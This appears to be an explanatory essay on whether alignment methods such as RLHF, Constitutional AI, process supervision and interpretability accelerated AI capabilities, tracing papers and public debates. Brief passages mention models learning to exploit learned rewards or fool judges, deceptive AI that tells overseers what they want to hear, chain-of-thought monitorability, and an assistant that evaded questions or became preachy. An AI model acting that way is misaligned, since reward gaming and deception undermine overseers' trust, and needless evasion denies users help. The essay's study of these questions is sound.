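TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the field took at least three years to do something that was already feasible. That should worry anyone who relies on replaceability, because it means an easy and valuable method can go untried for years. OpenAI itself nearly waited longer to release ChatGPT. Techyes reports that the ChatGPT team regarded chatbots as a backwater without a successful precedent, and that some members wanted to hold the launch until GPT-4 was ready.

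That last possibility gives the best estimate of how long the world would have gone without ChatGPT. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT caused such a stir because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have found this out by GPT-4's release at the latest. This is a good argument about the decision to release ChatGPT, but a weaker defence of RLHF. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI had tuned the first versions of GPT-4 with everything it had built for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. Without RLHF, GPT-4 would have needed a substitute for it too. Given how well text-davinci-002 worked, OpenAI would probably have found one in months, though nobody has strong evidence for a figure.

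One commenter concluded that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano disagreed, arguing that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. He thought a week's acceleration in 2018 did little harm, because so little work on reducing AI risk was under way that losing a week of it hardly mattered.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

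When Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, Habryka explained his estimate. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that products and the excitement about them accounted for half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to be responsible for 8–20% of that amount to account for $10 billion, which seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after Reuters reported a UBS estimate that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

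Christiano had complained that if people credited every influence so generously (GPT-3, the invention of transformers, decisions at Google, and so on), the effects would add up to far more than the total. A later commenter in the thread pointed out that the effects of independent causes combine by their squares, so the individual effects can add up to more than the total. If investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

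Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%. Their dispute over dollars had largely been a misunderstanding about the total. Another participant thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each spent $50 billion, with salaries at $300,000 and twice as much spent on equipment as on salaries, each would need about 55,000 people for AI alone, when they employed 100,000 to 200,000 people each. This commenter estimated that the major companies spent closer to $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, and $10 billion would be almost 7% of that. But a smaller total also makes the $10 billion harder to believe. By Habryka's method, only about $38 billion would then have depended on products, and ChatGPT would have to account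 for more than a quarter of it.

The two still disagreed about how much sooner artificial general intelligence would arrive. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He estimated the overall effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI spending did, so each dollar would count for three to five times as much. That multiplier alone turns one to two weeks into three to ten. The rest of the difference arose because he expected the $10 billion to attract further investment and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

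Such figures are sensitive to how fast investment is growing. If investment doubles every year, a permanent rise of 2–5% brings each later level of spending forward by about one and a half to four weeks. If investment grows by 25% a year, the same rise brings it forward by about five to eleven weeks, because ordinary growth takes longer to reach the same level. AI progress would come forward by less than spending, since it also depends on skilled people and new ideas. So Christiano and Habryka could agree on how much investment rose and still differ several-fold on how many weeks of acceleration it caused, depending on how fast they expected investment to grow and whether they expected the rise to last.

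These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which gives four to eight weeks or more. Christiano would have attributed much less than half to RLHF, because he thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Half of his range would be a few days to two weeks, so his figure for RLHF would be well below that. He also believed that if researchers had withheld RLHF to slow AI down, people would have kept underestimating what models could do, and investment would have risen more abruptly when they found out. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

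Habryka worried at least as much about which companies had joined the race as about the weeks involved. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI labs, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both companies had committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation that hurts smaller rivals more, and that a sudden wave of striking AI products might also increase public support for regulation.

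### Nielsen's broader argument

Later in 2023 Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, extended the criticism from RLHF to practical alignment work. He admired the honesty of Christiano's post but thought it only partly faced up to how much RLHF would hasten superintelligence. Nielsen compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, and customers, investors and governments likewise want AI only if it behaves predictably. He thought newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016. He concluded that most concrete alignment work is capability work, and that this creates a dilemma for anyone who takes the danger seriously, since safe systems may be impossible to build without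 such work.

Nielsen's mechanism is plausible, and it explains why the spillover from RLHF could be large even if the method taught models nothing new. Sydney counts against the Tay comparison, because Microsoft and its competitors pressed on after it behaved very badly in public. But by then ChatGPT had already shown them how large the market was. Nielsen also did not estimate how much sooner anything would happen, and his argument applies best to alignment work that changes how a product treats its users. In a post about *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, their survey of the method's weaknesses, a group of researchers complained more narrowly that RLHF had undergone a "capabilities capture", in which its effect on capabilities had become more prominent than its effect on safety, when it should have been a stepping stone to more robust methods.

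### What investment figures can show

By March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Heaven was describing a new "gold rush" around large language models and a multibillion-dollar deal between OpenAI and Microsoft. Investment in AI has risen steeply since. The growth up to 2026 doesn't prove that Habryka was right, let alone too cautious, because we can't observe how much would have been invested if ChatGPT had not been released. The growth also followed GPT-4, better models from several other companies and the spread of AI into programming, and any of these could have drawn in much of the money without ChatGPT.

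Breakdowns of the spending are more informative than the totals because they could show how much went into training the most capable models and how much into applications. Habryka's multiplier of three to five depends on that split. The breakdowns would need a consistent definition of spending, since venture funding, corporate research budgets and data-centre construction give very different totals. Christiano and Habryka had already misunderstood each other on this point. The best evidence of what would have been spent without ChatGPT would be the budgets that Google and Microsoft had drawn up for 2023 and 2024 before it came out.

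## AI feedback and step-by-step grading

RLHF depends on people to judge which of two replies is better, but they are slow and expensive, and a fluent reply on an unfamiliar subject can fool them. Alignment researchers expected this problem to grow as models took on harder work, so they looked for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, which they call scalable oversight. Constitutional AI gives much of the judging to another model, which follows written principles. Process supervision grades each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Both methods are likely places to find spillovers, because reinforcement learning improves a model at whatever the judge can score, and methods for building better judges of safety can also be used for other tasks.

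### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant that often dodged sensitive questions because the crowdworkers who labelled its replies had rewarded evasion. That December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to fix this in *Constitutional AI* (2022) without any human labels for harm. They also wanted to see how far AI could help supervise other AI, and to replace tens of thousands of labels with a short list of principles that anyone could read. Finally, they wanted to be able to change a model's training goals without collecting new labels each time, which would help any developer, whether or not it cared about safety.

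The researchers started from a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to point out what was harmful in its reply and rewrite it. The new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model critiqued and revised its reply four times per prompt, each time following one of 16 written principles picked at random. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model had written the rest. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

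The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made almost no difference to how harmless the result was.

The second stage was RLHF with AI labels for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to a prompt, and a feedback model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to one of the principles. One principle asked which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label came from the probabilities the feedback model assigned to the two options, rescaled to add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.75 and 0.25.

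Such a label carries more information than a human's bare choice. When the RLHF loss function described earlier is applied to a bare choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 3, or about 1.1, and a wider gap raises it. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it became almost certain every time, so the team limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, equivalent to a gap of at most about 0.4.

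The final reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers talked to the assistants and chose between their replies. They found the assistants trained with AI harmlessness labels less harmful than equally helpful ones trained with only human labels. The assistants trained with AI labels almost never dodged a question, but if trained for too long, they became preachy or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

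The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because Anthropic had told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a refusal with reasons to an evasive one. The older assistant was trained on labels from workers who had simply picked the more harmless reply. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap. But collecting them would have taken time and money, and skipping that step is the part of Constitutional AI that other developers could most easily reuse.

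### Cheap labels for any purpose

The feedback model can apply a principle about writing style as easily as one about harm. Bai and colleagues suggested using their method to change a model's tone or personality, and expected that developers could eventually train a model to be helpful without human labels too. They acknowledged that this gave the work "a dual use", since pernicious systems also became easier to train. They also found that larger models were better at identifying the less harmful reply, particularly when they reasoned first. A company with stronger models therefore gets better labels without doing more safety research.

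*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), estimated that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, before counting expenses such as training the annotators. At those prices, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $11,000 from a model and $122,000 from people. Saving $111,000 matters little to a leading AI company, let alone a state, but more to a university or a small start-up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes AI feedback as opening the field to people who could not afford human labels. For a large developer, the main benefit is probably speed, because it can revise a principle and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone.

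The textbook recommends trying AI feedback first, but predicts that larger operations will eventually add human data. Human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), finds that AI feedback can match human feedback for summaries and dialogue, though it inherits many of RLHF's problems.

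The Chinese company DeepSeek used AI labels to make its reasoning model R1 more helpful. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of replies four times with the order shuffled, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness, which it applied only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final round of reinforcement learning. With more steps on this reward, R1 might have learned to exploit it.

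Within about two years, a rival's company was using AI feedback for an ordinary commercial purpose, though it may not have needed Anthropic's paper to do so. The textbook credits *Constitutional AI* with introducing the term RLAIF, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* cites 2021 research on using language models as cheap annotators. Once models could follow instructions, asking one to compare two replies was a fairly obvious step. Anthropic probably brought the practice forward by months, and gave it a name and a tested recipe.

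### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used models to grade answers against rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had OpenAI models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine and science, based on a reference answer. Each item had a label such as "essential", "optional" or "pitfall". If three items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge model finds that an answer satisfies only the first two, the reward is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The judge model can instead read the whole rubric and give one overall score.

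*RubricHub* (2026) presents rubrics as a way around the main limit of RLVR, its need for a correct answer to check against. Rubrics can also help on tasks that have a correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that penalized spurious steps in mathematical reasoning which a simple right-or-wrong reward would have accepted. Other work used expert-written rubrics to train models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions, and the gains carried over to agent tasks the models had not seen. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how the use of rubrics spread to models that handle images as well as text.

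Training with rubrics is a larger capability gain than cheaper preference labels, because it extends reinforcement learning to work such as medical advice or a legal memo, where nobody can check the answer automatically. A rubric resembles a constitution written for a single question, but this is weak evidence that rubrics came from Constitutional AI. Teachers and examiners used rubrics long before AI, and *RubricHub* traces the recent work to RLHF and RLVR. Constitutional AI made it more familiar to let a model judge by written criteria, but a stronger claim about its influence on rubrics would be hard to defend.

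### Grading answers and grading steps

Human and automatic judges can also miss bad reasoning when the final answer is correct, and process supervision addresses this weakness. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, while a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct given the steps before it.

Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 15 rolls, sells 40 and packs the rest into bags of 10. A model writes three solutions to work out how many bags the baker fills. The step scores below are invented for illustration.

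| Solution | Steps | Final-answer label | Step labels | Predicted step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 − 40 = 50; 50 ÷ 10 = 5 | Correct | Right, right, right | 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 6 × 15 = 80; 80 − 40 = 50; 50 ÷ 10 = 5 | Correct | Wrong | 0.04, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 − 40 = 50; 50 ÷ 10 = 6 | Incorrect | Right, right, wrong | 0.98, 0.96, 0.05 | 0.05 |

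Solution 2 contains two errors that cancel out, so an automatic check of the final answer labels it correct, and an outcome reward model trained on that label learns to score such reasoning highly. Solution 3 goes wrong only at the end, but the label on its final answer doesn't show where. An outcome reward model must infer the location by comparing many solutions, whereas a process reward model learns it from the step labels. Solution 2 has only one step label because labellers can stop at the first mistake. Multiplying the step scores gives an estimated probability that every step is correct, which developers can use to pick the best of many attempts.

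*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, was an early comparison of the two approaches on grade-school problems. Outcome feedback produced correct final answers efficiently, while process feedback was better for producing sound reasoning. On this evidence, process supervision looked like a safety measure with little capability benefit.

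### "Let's Verify Step by Step"

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a different result in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Hired labellers graded about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and OpenAI released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. To get more from each label, the researchers chose mostly solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of human labellers, selecting solutions this way achieved the same result with about 2.6 times less data.

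In the main test, each reward model chose one solution per problem from up to 1,860 written by the same language model. The process reward model chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The advantage of process supervision grew with the number of solutions. It also held on 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

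The two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome model was trained on about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which a large reward model supplied both the process and outcome labels for the same solutions. Process supervision still did better at every scale. They thought Uesato and colleagues had found no difference in final-answer accuracy because a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

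The process reward model only picked out correct solutions from the 1,860 that the solution-writing model had already produced, including some to problems that model solved less than a tenth of the time. As with RLHF, this made existing competence easier to access, and it taught the solution-writing model nothing new. A developer could also use the reward model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

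OpenAI announced in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, "at least in the math domain". The claim that it was safer rested on a plausible argument that rewarding reasoning people endorse should make a model easier to understand and less likely to learn to exploit an imperfect measure of success. The experiments showed a capability gain, in the form of more accurate answers, but did not test whether any model became safer.

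It is also debatable whether this was safety research. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, co-wrote the announcement. But Lightman worked on a team called MathGen that was trying to improve models' mathematics, and the page for his July 2023 talk, OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, introduces him as a researcher on reasoning and reliability. OpenAI's announcement opened with a new record in mathematics before turning to alignment. A rival reading it at the time would easily have seen its value for improving capabilities, so the case doesn't show that safety work turns into capability work without warning.

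### Did process supervision lead to reasoning models?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. On AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Many people supposed that process supervision was responsible. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on human examples of step-by-step reasoning, as in the 2023 paper. In a summary of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the educational site DAIR.AI says that the paper "directly influenced" o1 and its successor o3, but gives no evidence. If process supervision was responsible, it had a very large spillover, because reasoning models account for much of the recent progress in mathematics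 and programming.

OpenAI has said little about how it trained o1. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's skill to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought and reports that performance rose steadily with more training, but doesn't specify what was rewarded. In an October talk, also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo said that good examples of long reasoning are hard to find because people rarely write down their inner monologue, so the solution was to have the model "develop its own way of reasoning by doing RL". That doesn't fit well with CSET's account of training on human examples, though OpenAI could still have rewarded individual steps.

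OpenAI's announcement does describe one use of a grading model like that in the 2023 experiments. When a "learned scoring function" chose among 1,000 of o1's attempts at each AIME problem, accuracy was 93%, compared with 83% for a vote among 64 attempts. The reward models in *Let's Verify* also chose among attempts, but OpenAI did not say whether its scoring function graded steps or whole answers, or whether it was used in training.

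OpenAI had also moved away from its 2023 safety argument, which called for people to endorse each step of a model's reasoning. With o1, it decided not to train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought, because a model that had learned to make its reasoning look acceptable would be harder to monitor. Rewarding mathematically correct steps would not necessarily break this rule, but the o1 announcement doesn't mention such rewards.

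Outsiders' guesses about how OpenAI's o1 works changed over time. In September 2024, *Reverse engineering OpenAI o1*, from the AI training newsletter Interconnects, pointed to reward models that score every step. A later post in the same newsletter, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, offered the simpler explanation that scaled-up reinforcement learning was enough, without any search over possible solutions. *o1 a technical primer* says that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how o1 works.

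DeepSeek's account of R1, published four months after the o1 preview, is much more detailed. The company first trained R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a pretrained model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward if it was correct and another if it followed the required format. Nothing graded the reasoning that led to the answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and during training it began to check its own work and try different approaches.

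*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its "unsuccessful attempts" for three reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to determine whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Finally, models learn to exploit a learned reward, and retraining the reward model to stop them takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers, the use *Let's Verify* had tested, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit did not justify the extra computation. The paper adds that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. DeepSeek had given it a fair trial, since its 2024 paper introducing R1's training algorithm had also studied process rewards.

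So a developer could build a reasoning model cheaply and without process supervision. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1's training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. DeepSeek may have benefited from o1, either because it already knew that reasoning models worked or because R1's starting model had seen o1's output on the web. To rule out the second possibility, DeepSeek repeated the training on a small mathematical model released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for a version with conventional training.

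The documented links between *Let's Verify* and the reasoning models are fairly thin. Some of the same people worked on both. Lightman joined the o1 team, and *Let's Verify* acknowledges Parascandolo's contribution to its training data. R1's developers reported a score on MATH-500, a test set they credit to Lightman and colleagues. Any further link, including the idea that OpenAI rewarded o1 for correct steps, is inference. The o1 researcher Noam Brown also described an indirect path to the model. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, he said that years of research had gone into it and that much of that research "didn't actually pan out".

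The claim that labs trained reasoning models with process supervision is an inference, but it has spread even to R1, where the published record contradicts it. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that DeepSeek trained R1 with a stepwise reward model based on human labels of correct steps. A rival's analysts could easily conclude from such claims that safety research produced reasoning models. The evidence better supports the view that process supervision may have helped OpenAI build reasoning models somewhat sooner, but that reinforcement learning on final answers would have produced them anyway.

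### Trained verifiers and proofs

Proofs can't be graded by checking a final answer, because they don't have one. *ProofVerifier* (2026) states that the reward has to evaluate the full argument. Developers who want models to write proofs therefore need a judge that can read a proof, and this need has brought step-by-step grading back in a new form.

Within a year of R1, DeepSeek adopted the kind of learned reward it had rejected for R1's reasoning training. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), mathematicians scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were mostly sound with small errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then predicts this score. It used the verifier as the reward for training a model to write proofs.

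*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a verifier and accepts a proof only if all eight of its independent readings find no error. If a single reading catches a subtle mistake 30% of the time, all eight would miss it only about 6% of the time. The rule also rejects more sound proofs, about 15% of them if a single reading wrongly rejects 2%. Eight readings by the same model will also tend to miss the same errors, so the real improvement is smaller than this calculation suggests. The system still outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting on a held-out set of proofs.

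The quality of the judge matters most when answers are hard to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with several kinds of verifier. For problems whose answers were numbers or simple expressions, average scores stayed between 28.67 and 30.45 whichever verifier was used. For problems with more complex mathematical answers, performance varied a great deal, and a strong verifier model became very important.

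Researchers have also continued to work on step grading for ordinary problems. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still uses outcome rewards, which give no credit for the correct part of a failed solution. They propose penalizing the mistake while preserving the good steps before it, though they concede that process reward models are often noisy. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually failed on mathematics harder than the standard benchmarks, and did worse than language models prompted to act as critics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a model can learn to fool a learned judge of steps, which brings back a weakness that automatic answer-checking had removed.

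Researchers have tried to make the labels more reliable by generating them with software. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to label steps in proofs written in ordinary prose. One of its baselines is a verifier trained on PRM800K, so OpenAI's dataset is still in use more than three years after its release. The open-source project *OpenR* (2024) also trained its process reward model partly on PRM800K. These are documented spillovers from *Let's Verify*, and because the data is public, OpenAI's rivals can use it as freely as OpenAI can.

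Most recent papers on verifiers describe their subject as mathematics or reasoning and barely mention alignment. But they share the central aim of scalable oversight, which is to find errors in work that people struggle to check. A verifier that could do this would help a safety team catch a model's mistakes, and it would also give a capability team a reward for tasks that now lack one. A programme labelled as oversight research could therefore add more to capabilities in future than process supervision did in 2023, particularly if it produced a reliable judge for open-ended research. Process supervision was applied to mathematics with checkable answers, where an easy substitute already existed.

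## Interpretability findings used to design and train models

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. RLHF and process supervision train a model, while basic interpretability only examines one, so researchers had some reason to expect it to contribute little to capabilities. They also wanted to use it to detect deceptive AI, which could write whatever its overseers wanted to read but would have much more trouble faking its internal processing. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* calls this reasoning simple and compelling, although its author no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

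Interpretability also had foreseeable commercial uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, which makes it hard to use opaque models to make them.

### Induction heads

The best-documented spillover began at Anthropic with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hoped that understanding the structures behind a model's outputs would help them fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones. They studied transformers, the networks behind most language models, whose many attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

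Suppose a text reads "Dr Quillon opened the door, and Dr", and each word is one token. A model can predict "Quillon" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data, by using two attention heads in different layers. At "Quillon", the first head records that the previous token was "Dr". At the second "Dr", the other head, called the induction head, attends to the position whose record matches the current token. That position holds "Quillon", so the head makes "Quillon" more likely as the next word. The circuit completes the pattern A, B … A with B for any tokens A and B. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

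Olsson and colleagues suspected that looser versions of this circuit explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They examined 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved by a large amount. When the team altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement came at that point too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

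*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since reported stronger evidence for somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on artificial token sequences that they had previously learned to predict from context. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

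### From a circuit to an architecture

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they predicted language worse than transformers did. Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), using two artificial tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it receives pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2".

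| Two-layer model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could neither remember a token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. In the example above, a short-term memory holds the most recent tokens. When "2" arrives, a multiplication stores it in a long-term memory because the token before it was "a". When "a" appears again, a second multiplication retrieves the "2".

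The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The two older designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6, so H3 closed 88% of the gap between the better of the older designs and the transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. But an older state space design with the same two attention layers scored 19.8, so very little of the hybrid's lead came from H3.

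Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for H3. Fu and colleagues attribute the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, published years before anyone described induction heads. Anthropic's work on induction heads gave the H3 team a reason to think such tasks mattered for real language. Much of H3's speed came from a better way of running the calculation on graphics chips, which had nothing to do with interpretability.

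In *Hyena Hierarchy*, an overlapping team (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) made the approach more systematic with a set of "mechanistic design" tests. They added tasks such as counting and arithmetic, and made recall harder by using more symbols and much longer sequences. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, their new design, Hyena, scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The designs that did best on these tests, which take little compute, also did best on ordinary text.

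At 355 million parameters, Hyena used about 18% less training computation than a GPT-style transformer and reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with the transformer's 9.1. For a smaller pair of models, there was almost no reduction in computation. Hyena's replacement for attention ran 100 times faster than an optimized version of attention on 64,000 tokens, but it was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens. The language models Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models at the time.

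### What became of H3 and Hyena

The advantage did not last. *Zoology* (2023), from the same Stanford group, compared 17 models and found that these designs still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Poor recall of information from earlier in the text explained 82% of the gap. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled such information better than a model of one of the newer designs with 1.4 billion. The interpretability work had helped researchers identify the right weakness, but H3 and Hyena had fixed it only in artificial tests. Hybrids that restored some attention closed 97.4% of the gap.

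Researchers kept using the tests after moving on to newer architectures. *Mamba* (2023), a more successful state space design, solved the induction-head task perfectly. Its developers credited the interpretability research with showing that the task predicts in-context learning. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) turned six artificial tasks into a procedure for screening new designs, including successors to Hyena. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) still used the induction-head task.

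Mamba is the strongest case for a larger spillover, because companies have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention, such as AI21's Jamba. However, the induction-head work gave Mamba's designers a useful test, which is a modest contribution to the design. Researchers already had associative recall as a test, and any team training a state space model on ordinary text would have noticed that it forgot things. The induction-head work probably helped them find out why sooner.

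### Whether to publish

H3 helped start a dispute among safety researchers about whether to publish interpretability work. Nate Soares, who supports such research, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep an insight private if it could significantly advance the most capable models. He conceded that secrecy would slow research and suggested a network of people across organizations who would share findings and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* shares his concern, noting that models people don't understand are "harder to improve".

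Others on the cautious side argued that improving capabilities is easier than alignment and that many more people work on it, so even a finding equally useful for both will mostly advance capabilities. Some of them wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values, where discoveries would be less useful for anything else. One reply was that if capabilities are easy because there are many ways to improve them, another way adds little, while a workable approach to alignment could add a great deal because there are so few.

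In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan found no general answer. They thought the decision depended on how much a finding helped alignment compared with capabilities. A commenter on the piece saw no reason to be more cautious about interpretability than about other research, and would withhold a result only if they strongly suspected it advanced capabilities. Defenders of openness also worried that barriers to publishing would stunt a young academic field whose typical paper has no effect on capabilities.

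They could also point out that hand-designed additions to neural networks rarely keep their advantage as models grow, and that H3 was a typical example. But if only a few ideas survive, we can learn little from the failures about how large the next success might be. The cautious side has a reasonable point, although it concerns a possible future gain and H3 is weak evidence for it.

The dispute also matters to rivals such as state B. If A's researchers follow Soares's advice, B will see their harmless findings but not the ones that advance capabilities. A public record showing no capability advances would then reassure B less, even though the secrecy was meant to slow the race.

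### Internal features in training

More recent work uses interpretability directly in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, in Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. It can detect a feature, which is a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept, such as whether a claim is true. The paper came from Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools.

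Researchers used a larger model with web search to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or invented, then trained probes to reproduce those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning used that score as part of the reward. Scoring with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the larger model.

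The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model inventing less in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote, which improved what followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The 58% reduction also required generating 32 candidate corrections and choosing the best. The gain was in reliability, since scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

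The method could matter more than this first result because it is a cheaper alternative to rubrics and trained verifiers. But a probe can only reward what the model already represents internally, and training it still requires labels.

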